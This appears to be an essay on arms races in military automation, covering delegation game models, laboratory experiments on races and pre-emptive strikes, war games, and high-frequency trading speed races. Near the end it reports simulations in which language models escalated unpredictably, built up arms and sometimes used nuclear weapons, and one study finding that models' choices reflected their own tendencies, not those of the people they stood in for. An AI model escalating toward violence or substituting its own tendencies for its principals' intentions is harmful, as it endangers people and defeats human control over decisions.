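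When the two states disagree about how dangerous the machines are, one overconfident government can be enough to make a cautious one automate. If A estimates *a* at 5 and B estimates it at 1, B delegates regardless of what A does. A then delegates too, although it expects a payoff of −10, compared with 0 if both had refrained.

Horowitz and colleagues give reasons to think that *s* could rise. Machine learning could help a state find its enemy's mobile missiles, and unmanned vessels could follow its nuclear-armed submarines. Any state that depends on those forces to deter an attack would then lose more by being slow. Even a lead only in conventional forces could push the weaker side to rely more on its nuclear weapons.

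They also describe what could go into *a*. Automated systems often perform badly in situations their designers did not foresee, and operators may trust them too much (automation bias). A malfunction may cause an attack that nobody ordered, or a machine may carry out its orders correctly but inadvertently do something the enemy regards as grounds for war. But Horowitz and colleagues know of no case of accidental war, so there is no direct record on which to base an estimate of *a* for such a war, and a government that wants faster weapons can easily choose a low figure.

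### Why limits on software are hard to keep

The two states have a better chance of escaping the prisoner's dilemma at *a* = 1 if they face it repeatedly. Suppose they agree to keep human control, and each will delegate permanently if it discovers that the other has cheated. Each state gets 0 per round while both keep the agreement. A state that cheats gets 3 per round until its rival finds out, then −2 per round forever.

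Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the value today of one unit in the next round. If cheating stays hidden for *k* rounds, restraint holds when

3(1 − *δ*ᵏ) − 2*δ*ᵏ ≤ 0, or *δ*ᵏ ≥ 0.6.

If the rival discovers the cheating after one round, a discount factor of 0.6 is enough to deter it. If discovery takes five rounds, the states need a discount factor of about 0.90, and if it takes twenty, about 0.97. The discount factor also reflects the chance that there will be no next round. When the required minimum is 0.90, even a perfectly patient government would cheat if it thought the rivalry had more than a 10 per cent chance of ending each round.

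For software, the delay could be very long. A state can keep its promise through years of exercises and inspections, then change a setting on the first day of a war. Schelling saw the same weakness in agreements about warning systems, where a breach that has any effect leads to war, and by then it is too late for complaints and compensation. The threat to delegate in future rounds does not deter a state that expects to win the current one by cheating.

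For any accident cost *a* below *g*, the condition for restraint is *δ*ᵏ ≥ (*g* − *a*)/(*g* + *a*). At *a* = 3, restraint survives five rounds of hidden cheating with a discount factor of only 0.68. As *a* approaches zero, the required discount factor approaches 1, because the threat that both will delegate loses its deterrent effect. Safer machines therefore make restraint harder to keep, though they also reduce the harm if it fails.

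Inspections could shorten the delay, but an inspector who examines a weapon's targeting software closely enough to see whether it can fire without approval may also learn how to fool it. The same few lines of code might reveal both. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe this as a general obstacle to arms control, because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens the security of the state that allows it.

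Schelling's suggestion to limit what is visible may be more practical. For example, two navies could agree to keep their missile ships farther apart, which satellites could check without anyone inspecting the ships' computers. If a missile then took ten minutes to arrive instead of one, waiting for a person's approval would be only a small disadvantage, and both *g* and *s* would fall.

### A simulated race in which both sides accept limits

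*Modelling a race for autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a Delft master's thesis written at the Dutch research institute TNO, simulates thirty years of competition between two fictitious states. The superior state has a larger economy, better technology and a head start, while the inferior state has a faster-growing economy and lower ethical standards. Wilmes varied the starting conditions over many runs to see which led to arms races.

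With no preventive policy, the inferior state usually won the races. It made up for its late start with more advanced autonomous systems rather than more of them. An agreement to limit the autonomy of both sides' weapons did not significantly reduce arms races. Some races shifted from quality to quantity as both sides accumulated permitted weapons. Under the agreement, the superior state also lost more often, including in runs without an arms race.

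Restricting the rival's access to funding, components and researchers worked better for the superior state. With these restrictions, it won most runs even if the rival retaliated in kind, but it could still lose if it required too much human control over its own weapons. Races also became rarer when both states reacted less strongly to each other, much as in Richardson's equations.

These results suggest that the same limits can affect the two sides differently, but they are weak evidence that the side with higher ethical standards would lose a war. The model does not simulate combat. It assumes that higher ethical standards mean more staff for each autonomous system and longer training, so some of the disadvantage is built in. It also assumes that greater autonomy poses a greater threat to the rival. Wilmes checked the model's structure with defence experts, all based in the Netherlands,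 but such checks cannot establish whether the more autonomous force would win a battle.

### Does the faster side win?

The delegation game has the same weakness, because it assumes that the faster side gains *g* from speed and the slower side loses *s*. If faster decisions do not make a force more effective, *g* and *s* could be close to zero, and even a small loss from accidents would favour human control.

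A simple duel, again with invented numbers, shows what this depends on. A machine fires first and hits with probability *m*. A person fires second and hits with probability 0.9. If any hit prevents a reply, the person fires only when the machine misses, so the person's overall chance of hitting is 0.9(1 − *m*). The machine is more likely to win when *m* is above 0.47, which is little more than half the person's accuracy. This is the case that worried Work.

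Now suppose that both sides can always fire, even if the other fires first. The machine then does better only if *m* is above 0.9, and its speed gives it no advantage. Schelling made the same point about gunfighters in the Old West. If both were certain to live long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would gain much by drawing first.

Most real forces fall between these two cases. A warship with one radar is closer to the first, and an army spread across a country is closer to the second. If a hit prevents a reply half the time, the machine needs to be right 62 per cent of the time. A state can therefore reduce the pressure to automate without persuading its rival of anything, by dispersing its forces or giving them spare parts and backup communications.

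The machine's accuracy also depends on its opponent's actions. Horowitz and colleagues warn that false data can make a neural network misidentify its inputs with high confidence, and they knew of no complete remedy in 2019. If such deception cut the machine's accuracy from 80 per cent to 40, the person would be more likely to win even the duel in which any hit prevents a reply.

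## Experiments with races, first strikes and simulated crises

The models above assume that each side works out its best move and makes it. Several experimenters have tested this by paying people, usually students, to play such games for small sums. A student who might lose ten dollars has far less at stake than a government that expects to lose its army, so the attack rates in these games are weak evidence of how often states would attack. Comparing different versions of a game is more useful, because if changing one rule halves the attacks among otherwise similar players, that rule may well matter outside the laboratory too.

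### Races with a finishing line

Harris and Vickers predicted in 1987 that a leader would try harder than a follower. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports that in Zizzo's 2002 experiment, leaders invested no more than followers, and that investment did not change with the gap between them as the theory predicted.

Kassab and Xie then ran their own race experiment and found the pattern that Zizzo had not. Ninety-four people played 470 races in pairs. The first to collect 16 points won 20 units, worth five Canadian dollars. In each round a player could stay put for free, take one step for 0.2 units or take two for 0.8, and saw the rival's choice only afterwards. If both moved, each got an extra point, to represent what firms learn from each other's research.

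This is a version of the race with single and double steps that Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues analysed. In theory, players who are level should both take double steps every time. A player two or more points behind should quit, and the leader should then take single steps to the finish. The players' average number of steps per round was as follows:

| Position at the start of the round | Long races | Short races |
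|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

People tried hardest when level and least when behind, as predicted. But the average effort of those behind was still high enough to suggest that many stayed in races they had little chance of winning. Some were only one point behind, where the theory allows them to keep trying. Players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time.

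Followers became more willing to give up with practice. Those who began with short races averaged 0.97 steps when behind, then 0.59 in the long races that followed. When the long races came first, the average fell from 1.10 to 0.95 in the short ones. So people may learn to give up against a small lead by losing a few races, but a government that falls behind in military automation has no practice races to learn from.

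A head start also saved money. In theory, two players who start level at zero spend so much that together they keep 10.4 of a possible 16.8 units. If one starts two points ahead, the other quits and nothing is wasted. The real players wasted something in both cases, but significantly more when they started level. Only five of the 470 races ended without a winner. This is weak evidence about whether rivals can agree to halt, because if both players stopped, they lost the prize and gained no safety.

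Silipo (2005) let players choose between cooperating and investing independently in another game based on the work of Fudenberg and colleagues. According to Kassab and Xie, players who started level cooperated more often than those who started with one ahead, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finishing line. The repeated delegation game suggests that this happens because the threat of retaliation weakens when little of the game remains. If so, an agreement would be hardest to keep between rivals who both think they are close to a decisive advantage.

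Zizzo's result probably differs from Kassab and Xie's because progress in his game was partly luck, so a follower could still hope for a good draw and a leader could not be sure that its lead meant much. Kassab and Xie removed luck, showed each player the rival's total, and had the same people race ten times. Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) studied endless races for many prizes and also found behaviour less sensitive to the details of the game than the theory predicts. People seem to respond to a lead when they can easily see how much advantage it gives.

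A race to automate involves a lot of luck, and rivals hide their progress, so it looks more like Zizzo's game. There is little reason to expect a slightly slower state to quit. A state may also have more to lose than the losers in all these experiments, who forfeited only the prize and what they had spent.

### Striking first out of fear

In Schelling's example, a householder and a burglar may shoot each other although neither wants to. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, tested this problem with a game. Two strangers each had 1,500 yen and a button. If neither pushed it for a minute, both kept their money. The first to push paid 100 yen, cost the other 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button, which gave that player something close to a pure first-strike advantage.

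Nobody could make money by pushing. But suppose a player thinks the other will push with probability *p*, and that each is equally likely to be quicker. Waiting is then worth 1,500 − 1,000*p*. Pushing is worth 1,400 if the other holds back and an average of 950 if both push, or 1,400 − 450*p* overall. Pushing is therefore better once *p* is above about 18 per cent, which makes this the assurance game again.

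Almost half the players pushed. Simunovic and colleagues then ran a version in which only one of the two players could push, so that player had nothing to fear. One person out of 26 pushed. This comparison is the most persuasive result in this group of experiments, because a player who was simply spiteful would have pushed in both versions. The frightened players were right to push, since waiting was the worse choice when about half the others were pushing.

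*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University and a smaller loss, 500 yen out of 1,000. By the same calculation, pushing now pays only if *p* is above a third. The share who pushed fell to 19 per cent, so this time those who pushed lost money on average. Thirty per cent of the men pushed, compared with 5 per cent of the women. Whether the other player belonged to the same group made no difference, but the experimenters had grouped the students by whether they preferred Klee's paintings or Kandinsky's, which gave them little reason for hostility.

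Governments are groups, and groups may be no calmer than individuals. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had 399 students play alone or in threes, with five minutes to decide in advance. About 40 per cent of individuals attacked other individuals, and groups attacked other groups at almost the same rate. Groups that faced a single person attacked about twice as often. Mifune and colleagues had not expected this last result, and suggest that the group had more to lose in total (1,200 yen against 400) or wrongly expected the lone player to panic.

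An opponent's nationality can affect whether people attack. In *War or Peace?* (2017), 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students each played against someone from all three countries. A player who attacked lost a little, and the victim lost everything. Chinese students attacked Japanese opponents 20 percentage points more often than they attacked other Chinese, and Americans 12 points more often. Japanese students attacked Chinese opponents 25 points more often than they attacked other Japanese, and Americans 11 points more often. American students attacked all three nationalities at about the same rate.

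Most of these attacks were defensive too. The attackers could afterwards switch to a blue button, which cost both players the same small amount and ruined nobody, and more than half did so, whatever the opponent's nationality. The players also expected to be attacked often. Japanese students thought that 62 per cent of the Chinese would attack them, and even the lowest average, for Chinese students facing other Chinese, was 34 per cent. With these payoffs and an even chance of being quicker, attacking pays once the expected rate passes 18 to 25 per cent, so the players' attacks made sense given what they believed.

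A television interview can change those beliefs, at least for a few minutes. In a second experiment, 127 American adults watched one of two real CNN interviews about trade with China. The optimistic interview reduced attacks on Chinese opponents, while the pessimistic one increased them and made viewers angrier. This supports Scharre's advice against announcing an arms race, though such an effect is easier to produce when people watch a short clip just before playing.

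### Being visibly ahead

Speed alone decides the button game, but in other games the stronger side wins no matter who moves first. Later experiments built on *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), in which two players earned money over many rounds and either could wipe out the other. Players showed no pure nastiness but strongly feared it from each other, and trust greatly reduced the hostility.

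*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) added weapons. In the experiment, 228 students in Australia played in pairs for 13 rounds, earning a few dollars a round from lotteries. A player could buy one "rocket" for a dollar in each of the first 12 rounds, and could attack in any round for $1.50. If the attacker had more rockets, the other player lost all past earnings and 90 per cent of future ones. If both had the same number, both were ruined. Attacking brought no profit, so players who cared only about money, and knew the same of each other, would never have bought rockets or attacked.

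When both players started equal and could see each other's rockets, 13 of 29 pairs (45 per cent) ended in an attack. In 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round, stayed level to the end and never attacked. In the other 17, one player got ahead, and 13 of those leaders attacked, nine of them immediately.

Abbink and colleagues then gave one player a head start of half a rocket. Attacks rose to 21 of 30 pairs, nine of them in the first round. Spending on weapons fell from $7.22 to $2.43 per player, partly because so many games ended early. A small lead tended to stop the arms race, as the patent models predict, but often because the leader had destroyed the follower.

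A larger lead seemed safer. Fifteen of the 21 attacks came when the players were only half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept at least one and a half rockets between them. This may be because a player can buy only one rocket per round. Someone who leads by half a rocket can be behind in the next round, while someone who leads by one and a half can wait, see what the rival buys, and still respond in time. If so, the safe size of a lead depends on how much the rival can gain before the leader sees it, and if automation lets the rival gain more in that time, the lead must be larger to be safe. However, the players chose these gaps themselves, and peaceful players may simply have been more likely to end up far apart.

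Hiding the rockets had the largest effect. When players could not see each other's stocks, they could not tell whether an attack would be suicidal, and only three of 29 pairs ended in an attack. One of those attackers said afterwards that it was a mistake. But the players still spent as much on rockets as before, $7.60 each. Secrecy also keeps the follower racing in the patent models.

Secrecy about fast weapons helps keep the peace only if the victim may be able to hit back, as a state with a second-strike force can. Hidden rockets deter an attack because attacking an equally armed player ruins the attacker. In the button game, a player who attacks too slowly is no worse off than one who never tries, so uncertainty about the other's speed deters nobody.

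Trade also reduced attacks. With unequal starts, attacks fell from 70 per cent to 27 when players could agree in each round to divide an extra seven dollars. They almost always split the money equally, and an attack would have ended the deals. Trade made attacks rarer, but players still bought about as many rockets as without it, which is an important distinction for a halt.

### Fighting now because the rival will be stronger later

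A state may also attack a rival that poses no threat yet. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested this case with students in Nanjing. In each of two stages, a rising player offered a declining player a share of ten tokens, and the declining player could accept or fight. A fight cost each side five tokens, and the winner took all 20 tokens. The declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning in the first stage and a 30 per cent chance in the second.

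Fighting at once was therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most ten in the first stage and could promise more later, but did not have to keep the promise. In theory the declining player always fights. Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature at a time:

| Version | Fights in the first stage | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57% | Always |
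| Declining player's first-stage chance cut to 70% | 41% | Never |
| Rising player's promise is binding | 44% | Never |
| Same partner in all 20 rounds | 37% | Always |
| Two minutes of free chat before each round | 29% | Always |
| Fighting costs 1 token instead of 5 | 72% | Always |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens instead of 5 | 27% | Never |

The theory correctly predicted the direction of the effects but not their size. A small change in the odds should have turned certain war into certain peace, but it reduced fighting by only 16 percentage points. Binding promises reduced it by only 12, partly because 42 per cent of the offers were still too low to make peace worthwhile. Chat reduced fighting more than either, although nothing the players said was binding. They seem to have used it to agree on an equal split, either five tokens in each stage or ten in the first and none in the second.

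Announcing a generous plan for the second stage had no measurable effect on whether the declining player fought. The declining players were right to doubt the promises, because rising players who reached that stage in the baseline offered only about half a token on average.

When fighting was expensive and the rising player offered all ten tokens at once, only 8 per cent of declining players fought, and in the later rounds almost none did. This fits Powell's calculation that a shift in power leads to war only if war destroys little enough. This result is less reassuring for conflicts between machines, if governments come to think they have little to lose in them because they risk fewer of their own people.

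A state that expects its rival's machines to be much faster in five years is in much the same position as the declining player. The experiment suggests that talks could help even without an enforceable treaty. But the declining player in the experiment had as long as it liked to think, and only it could start a fight.

### Simulated crises with machines

The American research organisation RAND ran a war game that, unlike the games described so far, included machines. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues describe it in a 2020 report. Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that they set it in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, with the United States, Japan and South Korea also involved.

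The players could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons, and they switched systems to more autonomous modes to show resolve. RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. If so, delegating decisions to machines as a threat is risky, because the machine making the next decision is less able than a person to detect that the threat has worked.

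This was one exploratory game, and the same players did not play a matching game with slower weapons. It shows how speed could cause escalation, but not how often it would. War game designers also have to decide in advance what the machines can do. For example, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game to include autonomous vehicles. If the rules make a machine quick and accurate, its victory is not evidence that real machines would be quick and accurate.

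Random assignment avoids part of this problem. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes crisis games in which the organisers varied what experienced players knew about a rival's AI. This design can isolate the effect of believing that a rival has capable AI, but not the effect of having less time to respond to it.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models make the decisions for eight imaginary nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

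*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the decisions of 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models simulating the same players. The broad choices were similar, but individual actions differed significantly, and the results depended on which model the researchers used. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A government that delegates decisions to such a model may therefore get choices that reflect the model's tendencies instead of the government's own.

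Experiments with newer models are also inconclusive. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 15 of them on about 2,000 high-stakes scenarios built on games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and they chose the action that was better for everyone 62 per cent of the time. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. More capable models have since replaced all three and may play differently.

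### Was it the speed?

A machine's aggression and its speed are separate problems. A government could retrain or replace a model that escalates too readily, but even a model slow to escalate would leave its opponents little time if it acted within a second. Most of these simulations cannot separate the two problems because the players take turns. A model that answers immediately gets as many moves as a committee that talks for an hour, so any difference between them comes from judgement rather than speed.

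Payne's study comes closest to varying the time available for a decision. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained when a crisis had no fixed end, and escalated much further when it faced a deadline. But the deadline limited the number of turns left, not the time the model had for each one. Like Silipo's cooperators near the finishing line, GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the end of the game rather than to time pressure.

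Players in the button game had 30 or 60 seconds, but almost everyone who attacked did so within the first second. In the experiment by Mifune and colleagues, individuals facing each other took 0.6 seconds on average and groups facing groups took 0.4. They had decided before the clock started, because waiting to see what the other side would do meant losing the chance to act first. Giving both sides more time would not have helped, since the advantage of acting first did not depend on the length of the window.

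A delay between the push and its effect might have helped, without requiring anyone to decide more slowly. Suppose a push took ten seconds to work, and the other player could see it coming and push back, ruining both. Attacking first would then gain nothing, and players would have much less reason to fear being second. *War or Peace?* collected decisions at different times in different countries, so its players could not race each other. They still attacked often, which suggests that belief in a first-strike advantage is enough by itself to prompt attacks.

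Mifune and colleagues say the effect of time limits still needs study. They suspect time pressure would strengthen fear, and note that requiring players to deliberate for five minutes may have affected the results. A direct test would keep the payoffs fixed and vary only how long players have to think before the button becomes active. If attacks rose as that time shrank, shorter warning times would be dangerous even between states whose weapons and intentions had not changed.

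Haste may also affect people who keep the final decision but rely on a machine's advice. A commentary from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, argues that if a machine cannot explain its decisions, people can only follow them, even when there is no hurry. Experimental results are more varied. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People with no experience of AI slightly distrusted the algorithm, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that training could reduce automation bias, but it helps only if the operator has enough time to check the machine's answer.

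## High-frequency trading: a speed race measured in market data

Stock exchanges have no turns, unlike most of the simulated crises, and their computers record each message's arrival time to the millionth of a second or better. High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, often to react to a price change before anyone else. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) notes that people on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions in the early 2000s. Machines now handle nearly all transactions in the main markets, and the race continues between them.

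### How one race works

Most exchanges use a continuous limit order book. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a certain amount at a stated price or better, and the book is the list of offers not yet filled. If the highest offer to buy a share is $99.99 and the lowest offer to sell is $100.01, the two-cent difference is the bid-ask spread. Market makers post offers on both sides and earn the spread. An investor who wants to buy immediately pays $100.01 for a share worth about $100, so trading immediately costs half the spread.

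The exchange's computer processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so one firm is always first, even if several see the same news at the same instant and respond with equally good equipment.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in a draft of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, give an example from 9 August 2011. It involves a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York. Both follow the S&P 500 share index, so their prices normally move together. At 1:51 that afternoon the futures price jumped by about 2.5 index points, and for a moment the fund's price stayed where it was. In such a moment, the race goes like this:

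1. Computers at several firms see the jump in Chicago and calculate that the fund is now worth more.
2. The fund's market maker sends a message to cancel its old offer to sell and replace it with a higher one.
3. Other firms send orders to buy at the old price.
4. The exchange acts on whichever message arrives first. If it is the cancellation, the market maker escapes. If it is an order to buy, the market maker has sold too cheaply, and the buyer can sell futures in Chicago to lock in the profit.
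5. The exchange tells everyone else that they were too late.

This is latency arbitrage, which means profiting from a public price change before others can update their quotes. The market maker also knows that its old price is wrong, but if four equally fast rivals try to buy at that price, it loses the race to update its quote four times out of five.

### Who pays for the speed

Budish and colleagues' model of this race shows who buys speed and who pays for it. In a simplified version with invented numbers, every hour 100 investors each trade one share and pay half the spread, *h*. The share's value also jumps by 6 cents 20 times an hour, and a market maker caught with an old quote loses 6 − *h* cents. Five equally fast firms compete, one as market maker and the other four trying to hit its old quotes.

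The jumps are worth 20(6 − *h*) cents an hour in total, and each firm wins a fifth of the races. Firms can choose either role, so both must pay equally well:

100*h* − ⅘ × 20(6 − *h*) = ⅕ × 20(6 − *h*)

The solution is *h* = 1. Investors pay 100 cents an hour, and each firm takes 20 of them.

Now suppose that a firm can become faster than its rivals for 15 cents an hour. Its hourly profit depends on what the other four do:

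| | The others stay slow | The others buy speed |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm stays slow** | 20 | 0 |
| **The firm buys speed** | 85 | 5 |

Each firm does better by buying speed whatever the others do, because it wins every race if it alone is fast and none if it alone is slow. All five therefore buy it, and each earns 5 cents an hour instead of 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) still describes the race as one. The remaining profit then attracts a sixth firm, which leaves each with less than 2 cents. Investors still pay 100 cents an hour, but 90 of those now go on equipment.

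The equation for *h* includes neither the price of speed nor the firms' reaction time. In the model, investors gain nothing when the race speeds up from milliseconds to microseconds, because the race costs them the same at any speed. Budish and colleagues call the race an "inevitable consequence" of the continuous order book. They blame the rule of serving whoever comes first, which an exchange could replace, for example with batch auctions.

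### From 97 milliseconds to 7

In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago. Older cables had followed railways and gone around mountains. The new one cost an estimated $300 million and cut the round trip for a signal from 16 milliseconds to 13. One industry observer said that anybody trading in both markets "has to be on this line, or they're dead".

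Three years later the cable was obsolete because microwave links had cut the round trip to 10 milliseconds, then 9, then 8.5. Microwave signals travel faster through air than light does through glass. Light needs about 4 milliseconds each way, so the round trip on that route could be cut by only about another half a millisecond.

Over the same period, the median duration of arbitrage opportunities between the Chicago futures and the New York fund fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. The median profit stayed level, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, reports the same result from the published article. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility, and Budish and colleagues estimate that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. In the published version, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) conclude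 that competition had "only raised the bar" for how fast a firm had to be.

So firms became about fourteen times faster and the prize did not shrink. When the prize is constant, firms have no reason to stop racing until speed costs more than their share of the prize. But the prize is not constant everywhere. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracks two-step arbitrage trades on cryptocurrency exchanges. On Binance, the most common delay between the two steps of one type of trade fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10, while the profit per trade also fell. Such a race could slow down by itself as slower firms become unable to cover their costs.

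A blink lasts about 400 milliseconds, and the typical window in 2005 was 97, so people were already too slow to compete. Traders in this market had delegated these decisions to machines before most of the acceleration happened, so the acceleration took no decisions away from people. Keeping people in the loop might prevent a race like this from starting, but once they have left, their slowness no longer limits it.

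### Finding the losers

The futures and the fund are only one pair of products. To measure latency arbitrage across a whole market, a researcher has to find races, but ordinary market data contain only the winners. If five firms try to buy at an old price and one succeeds, the public record contains a single trade, which could have happened for any reason.

Aquilina and colleagues solved this with the exchange's own message records. A firm that tries to buy too late gets a notice that its order failed, and a market maker that reacts too late gets a notice that it cannot cancel. A race occurs when several firms send messages about the same quote at almost the same moment and some succeed while others fail. The researchers used a legal power to demand information and obtained the London Stock Exchange's messages for FTSE 350 shares over nine weeks in autumn 2015. According to NBER's *The Race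 to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the sample covers 43 trading days and 2.2 billion messages.

The hundred largest shares each had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

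About 22 per cent of the trading volume in these shares took place in races. That figure depends on how close together messages must be to count as a race, and it rises to 44 per cent with a window of up to 3 milliseconds. An average race was worth only about £2, but the total came to more than £100,000 a day for the hundred largest companies alone. In one in five races, the winner lost money within a second.

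Latency arbitrage cost investors about half a basis point (0.005 per cent) of what they traded outside races, or roughly 50 pence on a £10,000 order. The effective spread averaged just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that trading would be 17 per cent cheaper without latency arbitrage. Extrapolating from one exchange in one autumn to stock markets worldwide puts the sums at stake at about $5 billion a year. That figure is the prize firms compete for, not the amount they waste on equipment. In the model, firms keep entering until they spend almost the whole prize on speed, but a few firms that are hard to catch could keep much of it as profit.

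The London data suggest that a few firms were faster than the rest. Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of the wins and 87 per cent of the losses, and the top three for about 55 per cent of the wins and 66 per cent of the losses. The same firms had large shares of both because they entered nearly every race, and a race can have several losers. Even the fastest firms regularly lost to one another.

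### What a lead was worth

In the patent-race models, a small lead can make the follower quit, but here it seems to have made followers invest. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that at Eurex, its futures and options exchange, the exchange's own equipment takes at least 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) between sending out a price and receiving a response. In February 2025, about ten firms managed less than 2,830 nanoseconds in the most active products, all within 43 nanoseconds of the fastest possible time. In London ten years earlier, winners had typically beaten the next firm by over a hundred times as much. The two figures measure different things, but neither suggests a leader that nobody could catch.

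The difference is probably due to the number of prizes. A patent race has only one, but traders race repeatedly, so a trader that closes the gap this month starts winning next month, and its earlier losses no longer matter. Leads also expire, as happened to the owners of the New York–Chicago cable.

It is harder to establish how many firms gave up, because the London and Eurex figures do not follow individual firms from year to year. In Global Trading's *The need for speed*, David Taylor, who heads a company that sells equipment to these traders, says the firms in the fastest tier react in nine nanoseconds. He calls them "few and stable" and says most of the competition happens in the tier below. Another supplier says in the same article that a slower firm with a good strategy can still profit at its own speed. Both suppliers have a reason to tell customers that speed is worth buying even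 for firms that cannot be the fastest.

Slower firms stayed in the London market. Those outside the top six supplied 58 per cent of the offers that others hit in races, so they were often the ones caught. They could survive these losses because they also earned money trading with ordinary investors. In the numerical example, a slow market maker loses every race, which costs it 100 cents an hour, but it collects 100 from investors and spends nothing on speed. Aquilina and colleagues prove that fast and slow firms can coexist in this way. A navy has no similar income to offset the loss of a warship that reacts too slowly to a missile, so a slower navy has a stronger reason to automate than a slower market maker.

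The size of the lead also matters a lot. A dark pool is a private trading venue that copies its prices from a public exchange, sometimes with a short delay. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a study in which high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96 to 99 per cent of dark-pool trades at outdated prices. The faster side almost always wins against opponents who cannot see that the price is old, but luck can affect the outcome when traders' speeds differ by only a few microseconds.

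### Does relative speed still pay?

Speed advantages are now so small that exchanges have to measure their cables. Deutsche Börse keeps the connections to its customers' computers equal to within 35 centimetres, or 1.75 nanoseconds, so that no customer gets a lead from a shorter cable.

With that advantage gone, firms look for others. A message with a new price takes up to 100 nanoseconds to arrive in full, and the price and quantity come last. The fastest firms start to send an order when the first part arrives, so in Boyd's terms they begin to act before they have finished observing. If the rest of the message gives them no reason to trade, they redirect the half-sent order to an address where the exchange's network discards it. Eurex has provided this address since 2020 to keep such orders from clogging its system.

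A French trading firm, Mosaic Finance, complained that rivals had gained another 3.2 nanoseconds by sending corrupted data, and that this had earned them hundreds of millions of dollars. The exchange, Eurex, calls the claims baseless, according to Slashdot's *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding Over a Way To Save 3.2 Billionths of a Second*. Eurex later changed how it counts messages, which Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* describes as an effective ban on the practice. Mosaic's figure is a competitor's accusation, but the dispute suggests that firms value even a three-nanosecond advantage.

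A trader can be the fastest without having good judgement. *Nanosecond Microstructure*, by Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, examines reactions in a European share-index future from January to August 2025. The fastest messages, sent in under a microsecond, mostly came 0.11 to 0.12 microseconds after the event that triggered them. Only specialised chips can respond that quickly, and they can apply only simple rules, such as buying if a price passes a threshold. A second group took between 1 and 10 microseconds, which leaves time for software to make a forecast. The fastest group was about six times as active, but the second group was better at anticipating the price 15 seconds ahead.

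It looks as if some competitors gave up a little speed for better decisions and stayed in business. However, Taibi and colleagues sorted messages by reaction time, not by firm, so one firm could have sent both fast and slower ones. They also measured how well each group of messages predicted prices, not how much money it made.

There is more direct evidence from China that a speed advantage still changes who gets which trades. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines orders priced exactly at the best available offer, which is hard to do repeatedly without an up-to-date view of the order book. From July 2023 to October 2025, the price moved over the next ten seconds in favour of these orders by about 2 basis points more than for other orders.

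They then used an accidental delay in the Shenzhen exchange's network. When the market opens, a surge of orders delays the detailed data feed by more than three seconds, which makes it no better than the snapshots that ordinary investors see. The delay clears sooner for some shares than for others. On 20 October 2025, it cleared after 38 seconds for one group and 47 for the other. Over 24 trading days, while only one group's data had recovered, precisely priced orders became more common in that group. Its prices also swung more within each second, and people with waiting orders more often traded just before the price moved against them. Which shares recover first has little to do with their prospects that morning, so the faster data probably caused these differences.

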